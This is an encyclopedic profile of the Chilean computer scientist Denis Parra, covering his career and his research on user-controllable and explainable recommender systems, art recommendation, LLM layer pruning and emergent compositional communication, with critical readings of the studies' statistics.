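# Denis Parra: career, research and views on human-centered AI

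## Career and research posts in Chile

Denis Parra is a Chilean computer scientist and an associate professor at Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (PUC Chile) in Santiago. He works on recommender systems, the interfaces people use to steer and understand them, and AI for medical images, and to a lesser extent on music and data visualization. In his UC Chile staff profile, *Denis Alejandro Parra*, he describes an interest both in algorithms that adapt a system to its user and in how such systems then change what the user perceives and does. The second interest places much of his work in human-centered AI, where researchers design and judge AI systems by how people use and understand them and how the systems affect people.

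### How recommendation works

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items, such as films or papers, for a particular user. In *Aprendizaje profundo en sistemas de recomendación*, a magazine article on deep learning in the field, Parra writes that the main role of these systems is to help people find relevant items when there are too many to look through. Amazon, Netflix and Spotify build much of their business on such software.

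Suppose Ana and Bruno both gave five stars to the same three thrillers and one star to the same musical. Bruno also gave five stars to a western that Ana has not seen. Collaborative filtering recommends items liked by users with similar tastes, so it puts the western on Ana's list. The only information it needs about the western is who liked it. Content-based filtering does not use Bruno's ratings. It recommends items whose features resemble those of items the user liked before, so it offers Ana another thriller, perhaps by a director she has rated highly.

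Each method makes up for a weakness of the other. Collaborative filtering cannot score a film that came out this morning because it has no ratings, but content-based filtering can as soon as someone records the film's genre and cast. Content-based filtering, however, will rarely lead Ana away from thrillers. A hybrid recommender combines the results of two or more methods. Suppose collaborative filtering scores the western at 0.9 and a new thriller at 0.4, while content-based filtering scores them at 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the western leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If content-based filtering gets 70% of the weight, the thriller leads by 0.61 to 0.48. Much of Parra's early research was about what happens when the user sets these weights.

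### From Valdivia to Pittsburgh

Parra studied engineering at Universidad Austral de Chile in Valdivia and qualified as a Civil Engineer in Informatics in 2004. (In Chile, "civil engineer" refers to a level of professional training, not a specialty in construction.) Parra's curriculum vitae lists software work during the degree from 2001 onward: a tourism information system for the national tourism service, an intranet at DMR Consulting in Santiago and, at the university, a learning management system and a search engine for Chilean research. Parra then spent almost three years as an IT consultant for an aquaculture services firm in Puerto Montt. In 2007 Parra co-founded a company in Valdivia, Perceptum TI, and managed its projects until the end of 2008. Parra also taught part-time at Universidad Austral between 2003 and 2007, mostly Java programming and software engineering.

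Parra moved into research in 2008, when he went to the University of Pittsburgh on a Fulbright scholarship for a doctorate in information science. He studied personalization and recommender systems under Peter Brusilovsky, and the two kept publishing together for years afterward.

During the doctorate, Parra spent two summers as an intern in Europe. From June to September 2009, Parra worked under Alexander Troussov in Dublin, at a Trinity College laboratory and at IBM, on spreading activation. This method finds related items in a network by passing a signal from a few starting nodes along the network's links. The nodes that collect the most signal count as the most closely related. Troussov, Parra, Brusilovsky and two co-authors published an algorithm of this kind in 2011. In the summer of 2010, Parra worked at Telefónica's research laboratory in Barcelona under Xavier Amatriain on implicit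 feedback, which is evidence of people's tastes from what they play or click rather than from their ratings.

In autumn 2010 Parra enrolled in a machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon University, near Pittsburgh's campus, because the most advanced recommendation techniques now came from that field. According to the magazine article, the course focused on graphical models and kernel methods, then the leading approaches, and gave neural networks one class near the end, as an interesting method that few people used. Two years later a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error of 15.3%, more than ten points better than the runner-up, and interest in the method surged. By Parra's account, neural networks took about three more years to spread to recommender systems. Parra's doctoral training therefore ended as the field's tools were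 changing, and the later work on medical images and language models relies on methods that the course had barely covered.

### PUC Chile since 2013

Parra completed the doctorate in August 2013 and joined PUC Chile the same year, the latter according to *Denis Alejandro Parra Santander*, a profile on the website of the Agencia Nacional de Investigación y Desarrollo (ANID), Chile's state research funding agency. Parra has regularly taught a graduate course on recommender systems since 2014. By April 2026 Parra had supervised 13 master's theses and three doctoral theses, and was supervising five students at each level.

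Parra continued to work with companies. He advised GoPlaceIT, an online real-estate company, on neural recommendation in 2019 and 2020, and Multiplex BioEngineering on large language models from September 2023 to the end of 2024.

From April to September 2023, Parra was on sabbatical at KU Leuven in Belgium, working on explainable AI and on generating text reports from medical images. Katrien Verbert, a professor there, had been writing papers with Parra and Brusilovsky since 2013. She also co-advises one of Parra's doctoral students, Ivania Donoso.

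The academic conference closest to this work is the ACM conference on Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI), which combines AI with the study of how people use computers. Two of Parra's papers won honors there, in 2018 and 2019. Parra was a general co-chair of the conference in 2021 and shared the role of program chair with Dorota Głowacka and Ofra Amir in 2024.

### CENIA, iHealth and IMFD

Besides the university post, Parra holds positions in three national research centers. ANID funds all of them, through two programs.

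CENIA, the National Center for Artificial Intelligence, is an independent non-profit corporation that receives long-term "basal" funding from ANID. Its sponsors are PUC Chile, Universidad de Chile, Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María and Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025), the center's annual report, reports 94 indexed publications for the year, against a target of 44. It also describes early versions of Latam-GPT, an open-source language model that CENIA is building with partners in more than ten Latin American countries. CENIA also works partly as a contractor for industry, with companies and public tenders bringing in about $644,000, equal to a little over 27% of the basal grant.

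The Millennium Institute for Intelligent Healthcare Engineering, or iHealth, is part of a second ANID program, the Millennium Science Initiative. PUC Chile, Universidad de Chile and Universidad de Valparaíso host it. UC Chile's *Millennium Institute for Intelligent Healthcare Engineering* describes the institute's purpose as making care based on medical imaging "more affordable and accessible to all Chileans". The institute works on every step from acquiring an image to writing the report on it, and Parra's radiology project concerns the report writing.

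The Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD) draws on the same initiative. It opened in June 2018, led by Universidad de Chile and PUC Chile with five other universities taking part, according to *Chile's New Interdisciplinary Institute for Foundational Research on Data*. Its researchers come from computer science, mathematics and statistics, political science and communications, according to UC Chile's *Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data*.

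Parra has been an adjunct researcher at IMFD since 2018 and has held posts at the other two centers since 2021, though the sources disagree on the rank of those later posts.

The curriculum vitae and Parra's homepage both list Parra as an associate researcher at CENIA. An event page at the Brazilian university UFMG, *Denis Parra*, lists Parra as a principal researcher, which is very probably wrong. CENIA does have principal researchers, but the annual report and ANID's fact sheet on CENIA, current to December 2024, both list Parra as an associate. These two documents are not perfectly reliable, since one lists Parra's colleague Domingo Mery as an associate and the other as a principal.

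Sources differ on Parra's title at iHealth. Parra's pages and the Brazilian page give it as principal researcher, though the Brazilian page may simply repeat a biography that Parra supplied. ANID's fact sheet on iHEALTH, also from December 2024, lists Parra as an associate researcher. The sheet has no principal grade, only associate, assistant and senior researchers, with the associates listed first. The two titles most likely describe the same position under different naming schemes, though a change of rank after 2024 would also fit. "Associate" is the safer title for any date up to the end of 2024.

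CENIA divides its science into five lines of research, and its report places Parra in the line on deep learning for vision and language, led by Felipe Bravo and Iván Sipirán. Claudia López and Marcelo Mendoza head a separate line on human-centered AI, although Parra leads a group with "human-centered AI" in its name. The report's table gives each associate researcher only one line, and a project that turns X-ray images into written reports is technically a vision-and-language project. The assignment reflects Parra's methods, and the weight of medical imaging in Parra's recent work, more than any loss of interest in users.

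IMFD's part in Parra's research is less visible. Two recent papers, one on language-model layers and one on invented languages, acknowledge funding from the institute. IMFD may also have played a part in his work with Bárbara Poblete of Universidad de Chile. They published a 2017 study of world news through Twitter and two later papers, with Parra's doctoral student José Miguel Herrera, on finding answers to questions in social media posts. ANID's profile lists Herrera as a data scientist at IMFD, but the 2017 study came out before the institute opened, so the collaboration did not begin because of IMFD.

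### HAIVis, CreativAI and recent results

At PUC Chile, Parra leads the Human-centered AI and Visualization group (HAIVis) and co-leads the CreativAI Lab with Rodrigo Cádiz, a professor of electrical engineering. Parra is also a faculty member of the university's AI laboratory, IALab. Among Parra's students, Donoso studies human-centered explanation in medical AI, Pablo Messina works on radiology reports, and master's students are applying reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to recommendation and music. Manuela Garretón, who finished a doctorate in 2023 on the effect of data visualization in public policy, now teaches at the university's School of Design.

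Music has been a steady side interest. A March 2021 version of ANID's *Denis Alejandro Parra Santander* lists a project on using AI to amplify musical creation. In 2020 Parra, Cádiz and two co-authors presented Latent Chords, a system that generates piano chords with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses examples into a small space of numbers and produces new ones from points in that space. In 2023 Parra and Cádiz, with Mauricio Araneda-Hernandez and Felipe Bravo-Marquez, published MUSIB, a benchmark for musical score inpainting. In this task, a program is given the music before and after a gap and has to write a passage that joins them in a musically sensible way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) noted that this is closer to how composers work than generating a piece from left to right, and that few researchers had taken up the task. MUSIB lets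 researchers compare the few existing methods on the same terms.

The collaboration with CENIA that Parra reported from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference is far more technical. A Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, represents each word fragment as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers that each turn it into a new vector. Some layers appear to do little, and engineers would like to remove them to make the model smaller. A popular test marks a layer as redundant if the vectors entering and leaving it point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity close to 1).

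Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that this test can fail completely. Parra is one of the seven authors, as is Andrés Carvallo, his former doctoral student, now at CENIA. The group proved that for any set of distinct inputs, one can construct a Transformer that gets every answer right, but gets every answer wrong once the layer with the lowest relevance score is removed. That score can be arbitrarily close to zero. The construction works because the layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while the other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

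A proof of this kind shows only that such a model can exist, so the researchers also removed layers one at a time from three real models, Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between the cosine score and the loss of accuracy was moderate in Pythia (−0.46) and very weak in OLMo (−0.15). Layer 16 of OLMo looked nearly irrelevant by the cosine test, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average. The paper's headline figure, that cosine similarity misjudged a layer's rank in 93.8% of cases, overstates the problem because it includes errors of a single place. Substantial errors made up 53.6%.

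The proposed replacement measures a layer's relevance by removing it and calculating what share of the model's accuracy above guessing is lost. If a model scores 75% on a test where guessing gives 25%, and 50% without a certain layer, it has lost half of its accuracy above guessing, so the layer's relevance is 0.5. A negative value, which occurred in some cases, means that the model does better without the layer.

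Hinostroza and colleagues then used both scores to remove a quarter of the layers from LLaMA-3-8B, a Meta model. When they chose the layers separately for each of eight benchmarks, the mean was 67.5 with the accuracy-based score, compared with 70.0 for the whole model, 59.5 for the cosine method and 61.8 for the best competing technique. Some advantage is expected because the method selects layers by the same measure used to judge it. When they used data from all eight benchmarks to produce a single cut model for every task, it still did better than the cosine version, by 65.0 to 60.1. The result depends heavily on the data used to choose the layers. The mean was still 63.2 with only one of the benchmarks, ARC-Easy, but fell to 50.2 with only the text collection C4. The method is also slow, taking 4.6 hours on average against under nine minutes. If engineers briefly retrain the model after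 cutting a quarter of its layers, the choice of method hardly matters, and even removing layers at random is competitive. The accuracy-based score is worth the extra time mainly for deeper cuts. With half the layers removed and the model retrained, it kept 42.2% of a normalized score, compared with 31.2% for the cosine method.

At NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine learning conference, Parra presented work on compositionality with the master's student Rafael Elberg, Felipe del Rio of CENIA and the PUC mathematician Mircea Petrache. Compositionality lets people who know "red cube" and "blue ball" understand "red ball" at once, but neural networks acquire it unreliably. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) tried to induce it through a game. One network, the sender, sees an image and encodes it as a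 string of symbols. A second, the receiver, has to redraw the image from the string. The networks have to develop their own language, which new generations of senders then learn from their predecessors. Linguists have argued that passing languages down this way favors those with reusable parts, because they are easier to learn.

The authors added three pressures to the game:

- The receiver must attempt a drawing after every symbol, which rewards messages that convey much early on.
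- A new sender must reproduce the picture that its teacher's message led to, and is free to use a different message.
- During this learning phase the sender gains by making its messages for different images as unlike each other as possible.

The main measure was topographic similarity, which is higher when images that share more attributes also get more similar messages. On Shapes3D, a set of 480,000 computer-generated scenes that vary in six attributes such as color and shape, topographic similarity rose from 0.244 to 0.292. The receiver needed 7 symbols for a good drawing, down from 10, and the final drawings were slightly more accurate. The improvement was modest, and results were mixed on a second dataset, MPI3D, which shows a robot arm handling objects. There the similarity rose from 0.133 to 0.153 but the drawings got worse, and the second pressure alone gave a slightly higher similarity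 of 0.156.

Structure also doesn't guarantee that a message is useful. When Elberg and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the attributes of Shapes3D scenes from the messages, it was right 45% of the time, compared with 72% for a conventional representation made of continuous numbers. Both datasets are synthetic and free of noise, and the researchers leave natural photographs to future work.

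## User control over recommendations

User controllability is the degree to which users can change how a system produces its recommendations. In his dissertation, *User Controllability in a Hybrid Recommender System* (2013), Parra counts many actions as control, from rating an item to changing how much a feature of the items matters. Transparency is a separate property that lets users see how the system works. A label such as "recommended because you liked this director" makes a film service more transparent but gives the user no control, while unlabeled sliders would give the user control without showing how the system works. Much personalization software offers neither and updates its recommendations based on what people click or buy.

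In hybrid recommenders, too, engineers usually choose the weights of the combined methods by testing them on past data, and users see only the result. Parra asked whether people would be more engaged and have a better experience if they could set the weights themselves. He also expected a drawback, because using controls takes effort that a ready-made list does not. Earlier experiments by other researchers had given him reason to expect this. In a system that recommended ways to save energy, experts were more satisfied with interfaces that gave them more control, but novices preferred fewer settings.

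### What ratings and listening habits reveal

Parra's earlier doctoral work aimed to infer people's tastes without their help. In *Improving Collaborative Filtering in Social Tagging Systems* (2009), he and Brusilovsky tried to recommend papers to users of CiteULike, a website where researchers stored, tagged and rated articles.

Classic collaborative filtering finds "neighbors" whose ratings correlate with the user's own, then ranks the articles those neighbors liked. CiteULike's ratings were poorly suited to this because the site gave each article two stars by default, and 21% of users had left all their articles at that rating. In all, 34% of users had given all their articles the same rating.

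Parra and Brusilovsky therefore looked for neighbors by comparing tags. They used BM25, a search-engine formula that scores how well a document matches a query, treating one user's tags as the query and each other user's tags as a document. They also changed the ranking step by multiplying each predicted rating by log₁₀(1 + n), where n is the number of neighbors who had rated the article. A prediction of 2.0 based on one neighbor falls to 0.6, so it ranks below a prediction of 1.5 based on nine neighbors, which stays at 1.5.

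In a pilot with ten users, four of them from the researchers' laboratory, the classic method did noticeably worse than the new ones. The larger test used data from 784 users and 26,599 articles. Parra and Brusilovsky hid some of each user's articles and used mean average precision (MAP) to measure how well the methods recovered them. MAP is higher when more of the relevant items appear near the top of the list.

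The classic method scored 0.129. Comparing tags alone lowered the score to 0.088, and the new ranking alone raised it to 0.143, though that gain was not statistically significant. Using both raised it to 0.194, probably because tags bring in more neighbors, including many poor matches, and the new ranking pushes down articles that only one or two neighbors liked. Comparing tags also let the system recommend something to 99% of users, up from 81%.

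When ratings are unreliable or missing, behavior might replace them. In *Walk the Talk*, Parra-Santander and Amatriain (2011) tested this on users of Last.fm, a service that logs the music people play. Participants rated albums from their own listening history on a scale of one to five stars. They had to be over 18 and have more than 5,000 logged plays, according to Parra's lecture slides, *Retroalimentación Implícita* (2018). The dataset held 10,122 entries from 114 people.

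A linear regression showed a strong relation between how often people had played an album and how they rated it. The only other variable with a significant effect was how recently they had played it. The album's popularity among all Last.fm users added little.

A linear model can predict impossible ratings, such as 5.6 stars on a five-star scale, and it treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five. In *Implicit Feedback Recommendation via Implicit-to-Explicit Ordinal Logistic Regression Mapping*, Parra, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2011) instead used a model that estimates the probability of each star rating and allows for differences between generous and strict raters. They then gave the inferred ratings to a recommender and tested it on 2,549 other Last.fm users. Its mean average precision (MAP) was 0.122, compared with 0.101 when the recommender used raw play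 counts. Taking the logarithm of the play counts gave 0.123, so inferring ratings was no better than this simpler adjustment. The model was also based on data from heavy listeners, and the relation between listening and ratings may be weaker among people who play little music.

### TalkExplorer

In 2013, Verbert, Parra, Brusilovsky and Erik Duval presented TalkExplorer, an interactive tool for choosing talks at academic conferences, in *Visualizing recommendations to support exploration, transparency and controllability*. The tool was part of Conference Navigator, a University of Pittsburgh website where attendees browse a conference program and bookmark talks.

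TalkExplorer draws each talk as a small circle on a map. Users choose which sources to display: other attendees, tags, or software agents that each recommend talks by a different method. The map groups talks by the sources they share. In one example from the dissertation, the map shows Parra's 13 bookmarks alongside two agents' recommendations. Eleven bookmarks form a separate cluster, one was also recommended by one agent, and one sits in the middle because both agents recommended it.

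The researchers watched attendees at two conferences in 2012 think aloud as they used the tool. People were more likely to select a talk when it lay where several sources overlapped. However, the researchers had told participants to use at least three sources, so the study could not show whether people would compare sources by choice. Participants also struggled with more than three sources at once. For the next system, Parra fixed the number at three and replaced the map with a more familiar Venn diagram.

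### How SetFusion works

That system was SetFusion, also built into Conference Navigator. Parra and Brusilovsky, in *User-controllable Personalization*, describe a version that combines three methods:

- Bookmark popularity ranks talks by how many Conference Navigator users have bookmarked them.
- The content-based method compares the words in a talk's title and abstract with those of papers the user bookmarked earlier. Rare words count for more.
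- Author popularity ranks a talk by the citations of its most-cited author.

Only the content-based method takes any account of who the user is. The other two give everyone the same ranking.

Each method has a colored slider that sets its weight between 0 and 1. After moving the sliders, the user presses a button to re-rank the list. A Venn diagram beside the list has one ellipse per method and a small circle for each talk. Hovering over a circle shows the talk's title, and clicking on a region filters the list to the talks in it, such as those that all three methods recommended. Colored bars next to the talks in the list also show which methods recommended them. Users control the recommendations through the sliders and the filter, while the bars and circles provide transparency.

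The three methods score talks on different scales, so SetFusion uses only each talk's position in each method's ranking:

score = (sum of weight ÷ rank, over the methods that recommended the talk) × (number of those methods)

Suppose a user is choosing among talks on privacy, archives and Wikipedia. The slider for author popularity stays at 0.4 while the user changes the other two sliders.

| Talk | Position in the rankings | Score with content at 0.8 and bookmarks at 0.2 | Score with content at 0.2 and bookmarks at 0.8 |
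|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1st by content | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Archives | 4th by content, 2nd by bookmarks | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Wikipedia | 1st by author popularity | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the first setting, the archives talk scores (0.8 ÷ 4 + 0.2 ÷ 2) × 2 = 0.6 and comes second to the privacy talk. With the second setting, it scores (0.2 ÷ 4 + 0.8 ÷ 2) × 2 = 0.9 and comes first. The privacy talk drops to last place, behind the Wikipedia talk, whose score stays the same.

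The formula strongly favors each method's top-ranked talk, and the second-ranked talk gets only half as much from that method. It also doubles or triples the score of talks that several methods recommend. Users have no slider for this bonus, so the designers still set part of the mix.

### The laboratory study

Parra and Brusilovsky tested SetFusion on 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon, most of whom had a PhD or were working toward one. Each participant went through the papers from one year's iConference, an academic conference on information, and bookmarked the relevant ones. The content-based method used these bookmarks to make its recommendations.

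Participants then searched papers from two other years, using SetFusion for one year and a plain ranked list for the other. They looked for at least 15 papers that would interest them or their colleagues. Half the participants used SetFusion first. The plain list combined the same three methods with fixed weights of 0.6 for content and 0.4 for each of the other two. At the end, participants rated the relevance of all the papers from one to five.

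People bookmarked 616 papers in SetFusion, 58% of them after using the sliders and 28% after using the Venn diagram. But the number and quality of their choices hardly differed between SetFusion and the plain list. They made about 16 bookmarks each with either interface, and the average ratings were 2.46 for SetFusion and 2.48 for the list.

SetFusion raised MAP by 0.08, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.016). This is the study's best evidence that control produced better lists, but the comparison is uneven because the plain list has one score per person, while SetFusion's score is averaged over all the lists a person made by moving sliders or filtering. Parra and Brusilovsky acknowledge this problem. The other ranking measures showed no reliable advantage for SetFusion.

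There is better evidence that the Venn diagram's overlaps are useful. In SetFusion, papers recommended by all three methods had an average rating of 3.28, compared with 2.38 for those recommended only by bookmark popularity and 2.17 for those recommended only by author popularity. They also had the highest average rating in the plain list, at 2.96, although its users couldn't see which methods had recommended them. Agreement between methods is therefore a useful sign of relevance that the diagram lets users see.

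The clearest effect on opinion was that participants agreed more strongly, by 1.1 points (p < 0.001), that they understood why the system recommended the talks. But SetFusion added both control and transparency, which the plain list lacked. The gain in understanding probably came from the diagram and the colored bars, as the researchers suspect, in which case it is little evidence of what control does.

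People's opinions of SetFusion depended on whether they used it before or after the plain list. On five of ten survey questions, including overall satisfaction and willingness to use the system again, SetFusion had a significant advantage only when people used it second. Parra and Brusilovsky suggest that using the plain list first trained people for the more complex interface.

Their regression coefficients better fit the explanation that people who had just used the controls missed them when they moved to the plain list. The plain list scored 0.97 points lower in overall satisfaction when it came second, while SetFusion scored only 0.12 points higher (−0.97 + 1.09 = 0.12). In the first round, before anyone could compare the interfaces, satisfaction did not differ significantly between them.

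The times follow the same pattern. People spent about 15 minutes with SetFusion whether it came first or second, while time on the plain list fell from 12.8 minutes when it came first to 7.7 when it came second. The paper reports an 82% increase in time spent when SetFusion came second, but that figure is a regression term that cancels out the general drop in time between the two rounds.

At the end, 36 of the 40 participants preferred SetFusion and the other four liked both. Only 17.5% thought SetFusion took more effort than the plain list, while 60% thought the list took more. These results call for some caution because participants could easily guess which interface was the new one, and a single session cannot show whether they liked SetFusion for its lasting value or its novelty.

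Some people had little use for the controls. Native English speakers performed about half as many actions as others on the sliders and the diagram, probably because they could skim the titles quickly. People who had followed a recommender's advice before used the sliders more. The two tools also competed for attention, and those who relied on the sliders thought less of the diagram. One participant, tired from keeping everything in mind, gave up on the diagram. Three others pointed out that a list of at most 60 papers is short enough to read through.

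### Trials at real conferences

Results from the field trials were less favorable. Parra ran the first in early 2013 at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, with an earlier version of SetFusion that recommended papers by co-authors of the user's favorite authors instead of the most-bookmarked talks. Conference Navigator randomly invited 161 users to try either SetFusion or a plain list. Of the 84 people invited to SetFusion, 22 used it, compared with 15 of 77 for the list. The difference was not significant, and Parra calculated that reliably detecting a difference of that size would have taken 613 people.

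SetFusion users explored 16.8 talks on average, compared with 7.3 for users of the plain list (p = 0.045). But this count included hovering over circles in the Venn diagram, which only SetFusion users could do. Without hovering, the averages were 10.7 and 7.3, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.58). Bookmarks and time spent did not differ significantly either.

One control in the interface used at CSCW backfired. It let people rate talks, but the ratings didn't affect the recommendations. Three people rated all 20 papers on the screen, pressed the button to update the list, and left the page. Parra removed the rating control for the laboratory study.

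Later in 2013, attendees of two more conferences, Hypertext and UMAP, could use the improved version. These trials had no plain list for comparison, so they show only how people used SetFusion outside the laboratory. About half of those who logged in to Conference Navigator opened SetFusion (27 of 51 at Hypertext and 50 of 95 at UMAP), but only three people at Hypertext and 14 at UMAP bookmarked anything there. Only one person at each conference filtered the list by clicking on the Venn diagram.

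The sliders also mattered less at UMAP, where people made 32% of their SetFusion bookmarks after using the sliders, compared with 58% in the laboratory (p = 0.005). The dissertation reports that 11 of 27 UMAP users moved the sliders, compared with 30 of 40 in the laboratory, and calls the difference not significant. However, a standard test of those two proportions gives a significant difference, with p about 0.01 or lower.

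Twelve attendees of the two conferences answered a survey. Their overall satisfaction averaged 3.67 out of 5, significantly below the 4.28 in the laboratory, and they found the interface harder to get used to. Parra attributes this to the short training session that laboratory participants had and attendees did not. The lack of training would also account for the neglected Venn filter, since few people would think to click on the background of a diagram. But the laboratory participants were also paid $12 an hour and had to find 15 papers, so they had much more reason to learn a new tool than attendees who had a program to skim.

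The studies suggest that people with a demanding task and some training will use controls and like having them, but there is little sign that they end up with better items. This is a narrower answer than Parra hoped for. He expected controls to be more useful in areas such as film and music, where nobody can read through all the options. He later worked with Ivana Andjelkovic and John O'Donovan on user control in Moodplay, a music recommendation system.

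Brusilovsky returned to the problem of separating control from transparency in *The effects of controllability and explainability in a social recommender system* (Tsai and Brusilovsky, 2021). Tsai and Brusilovsky noted that researchers still knew little about how the two work together. Their system, Relevance Tuner+, lets users adjust the mix of several recommendation sources, as SetFusion does, and explains both the mix and each source. They examined the effects of control and explanation in a controlled study with 50 people.

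## Explanation, fairness and the limits of accuracy

SetFusion gave people a better sense of why they got their recommendations, but the papers they chose were hardly better. Parra later examined that sense of understanding more closely in studies of art recommendation. Explainability is a system's ability to give understandable reasons for its outputs. Parra's group measures it by asking people how far they agree with the statement "I understood why the art images were recommended to me." This measures how well people feel they understand, though some might still be unable to predict what the system would recommend next.

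Explanations can also raise people's trust or persuade them to accept a recommendation, and these aims can conflict. Suppose an online gallery tells a customer that it recommends a seascape because the picture is as bright as one she bought last year. She now understands the recommendation, but if she thinks brightness is a poor reason to buy a painting, she may trust the gallery less and not buy the seascape. A note that three other people are looking at the seascape might persuade her to buy it without helping her understand why the gallery recommended it.

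Persuasion was part of the motive for the research. In *Algorithmic and HCI aspects for explaining recommendations of artistic images*, Dominguez, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues (2020) point out that artists in a physical gallery can encourage visitors to buy, but online stores have no one to do this.

### Explaining art recommendations

The studies used paintings from UGallery, an online store that sells one-off works by emerging artists. Collaborative filtering doesn't work there because a painting leaves the catalog as soon as one person buys it, so the recommender has to rely on the image itself. In simulations, *Exploring Content-based Artwork Recommendation with Metadata and Visual Features* (2017) found that features from a neural network worked better than curated descriptions or simple visual measures. According to the paper, however, such features would be hard to explain to users.

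Dominguez, Messina and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Explanations and Algorithmic Accuracy on Visual Recommender Systems*, tested the trade-off between accuracy and explainability on people. Their neural algorithm used AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, to turn each painting into 4,096 numbers that people can't interpret. Their "attractiveness" algorithm, which had been less accurate in earlier tests, used seven measures that people can understand, including brightness, saturation, sharpness and contrast.

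Both algorithms compared a new painting with each one the user had liked and averaged the highest few similarities. If they averaged the top two, a painting with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 would score 0.8. Leaving out the 0.1 makes sense because people often want something that resembles a few of their favorites rather than all of them.

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.40 for about ten minutes. Each person liked at least ten paintings, then rated ten recommendations from each algorithm and answered a survey after each set. Of the 200 people who finished, 121 passed the attention checks. (As printed in the 2020 article, one check kept only people who agreed that the North Pole is warmer than the Sahara, which is presumably a misprint.)

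Participants were randomly split into three groups. Group 1 saw no explanations. Group 2 saw, beside each recommendation, the three most similar paintings they had liked. Group 3 saw the same explanations for the neural algorithm, but for the attractiveness algorithm they saw a bar chart of the visual measures and the single most similar painting. The survey scores below run from 0 to 100 and the ratings from 1 to 5.

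| Algorithm | Explanation | Understanding | Relevance | Trust | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | None (group 1) | 66.2 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 3.55 |
| Neural | Three similar paintings (group 2) | 83.5 | 80.0 | 75.9 | 3.67 |
| Neural | Three similar paintings (group 3) | 84.2 | 82.3 | 77.7 | 3.90 |
| Attractiveness | None (group 1) | 51.4 | 53.6 | 63.7 | 3.23 |
| Attractiveness | Three similar paintings (group 2) | 74.0 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 3.00 |
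| Attractiveness | Bar chart (group 3) | 70.4 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 2.99 |

Explanations clearly improved understanding with both algorithms, but the evidence for other benefits is weaker. For the neural algorithm, groups 2 and 3 saw the same interface, so any difference between them comes from chance or from the other algorithm they tried. Yet the gain in relevance over group 1 was significant only for group 3, and satisfaction with the interface was 76.6 in group 2 and 69.9 in group 3. With about 40 people in each group, differences of that size are weak evidence of a benefit.

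The test for differences between groups may also have been too strict. The paper gives the significance threshold, 0.05 divided by three, as 0.0017 instead of 0.0167. If the researchers used the printed threshold, they could have missed real effects.

### Trust and the weaker algorithm

Explanations helped people understand the attractiveness algorithm's recommendations much better but did not raise their trust. Trust was lowest with the bar chart, the most transparent explanation in the study, although the drop from 63.7 to 55.4 was not significant. *Towards Explanations for Visual Recommender Systems of Artistic Images*, a preliminary report by Dominguez, Messina and colleagues (2018), described the same pattern, with both understanding and trust rising for the neural algorithm.

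Trust differed significantly only between the two algorithms, and only when people saw explanations. Without explanations, the neural algorithm scored 5.6 points higher on trust, a difference that could be due to chance. With them, it scored 13.2 points higher in group 2 and 22.3 in group 3. (The paper's text gives other figures for trust, which its table lists under willingness to use the system again.) Explanations plausibly helped people tell a good recommender from a poor one, which would benefit customers even if the store with the poor recommender sold less.

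The 2020 article therefore advises developers to make sure that an algorithm is accurate enough before they work on explaining it. It also cites an earlier study of an art recommender, in which Henriette Cramer and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations but did not make them trust the system more.

The researchers fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to the survey answers to trace how the effects were connected. In this model, explanations increase understanding, understanding increases trust, and trust affects satisfaction almost three times as much as understanding does. Dominguez and colleagues suggest that people may trust only what they understand. But participants reported understanding, trust and satisfaction in the same survey, so the data cannot establish which came first.

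The second experiment in the 2020 article shows this problem clearly, because in its model, trust influences understanding. 177 people used a newer neural recommender on a phone or a computer. Half always saw the explanation, which was the most similar painting they had liked, and half could choose whether to show it. Based on Parra's work on user control, the group expected this choice to improve people's experience, but it had no significant effect.

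Explanations showed little sign of persuading people in either experiment. In the first, they did not significantly change the ratings. In the second, people on phones liked 64% of the paintings when the explanation was always visible and 72% when it was optional, while on computers the figures were 60% and 63%. Neither difference was significant. When people were asked whether they had used the explanations to decide, their answers averaged between 47 and 55 out of 100. Neither experiment measured purchases, and each lasted a single session, so the results provide little evidence about whether explanations would sell paintings or keep customers' trust over time.

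### Prediction error and filter bubbles

Parra argued more broadly against judging recommenders by accuracy alone in an article for *Bits de Ciencia*, a computing magazine from Universidad de Chile. The article is undated but almost certainly from 2017, since it calls the 2016 RecSys conference the latest one and links to the archived Obama White House website.

In the article, Parra blames part of the problem on the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009. Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its rating predictions by 10%. Parra credits the contest with drawing engineers to the field and speeding up work on algorithms, but argues that it also focused research on films and on measures of prediction error.

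The best known of these is root mean squared error (RMSE). If a system predicts 4.5 and 2 stars for films that a user rates 4 and 3, it is off by 0.5 and 1. The squares of those errors average 0.625, and the RMSE is the square root of that, about 0.79. A system can lower its RMSE by predicting 1.5 stars instead of 2 for a film the user would hate, but the user won't notice because the system wouldn't recommend the film either way.

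Parra writes that small improvements in RMSE don't correlate at all with greater satisfaction, and that diversity, transparency and a sense of control matter a great deal. The article gives no data to support such an absolute claim. The art studies support a milder one, that large differences in accuracy matter very much and an explanation can't make up for them. In group 2, for example, satisfaction with the interface was 76.6 for the neural algorithm and 61.7 for the attractiveness algorithm.

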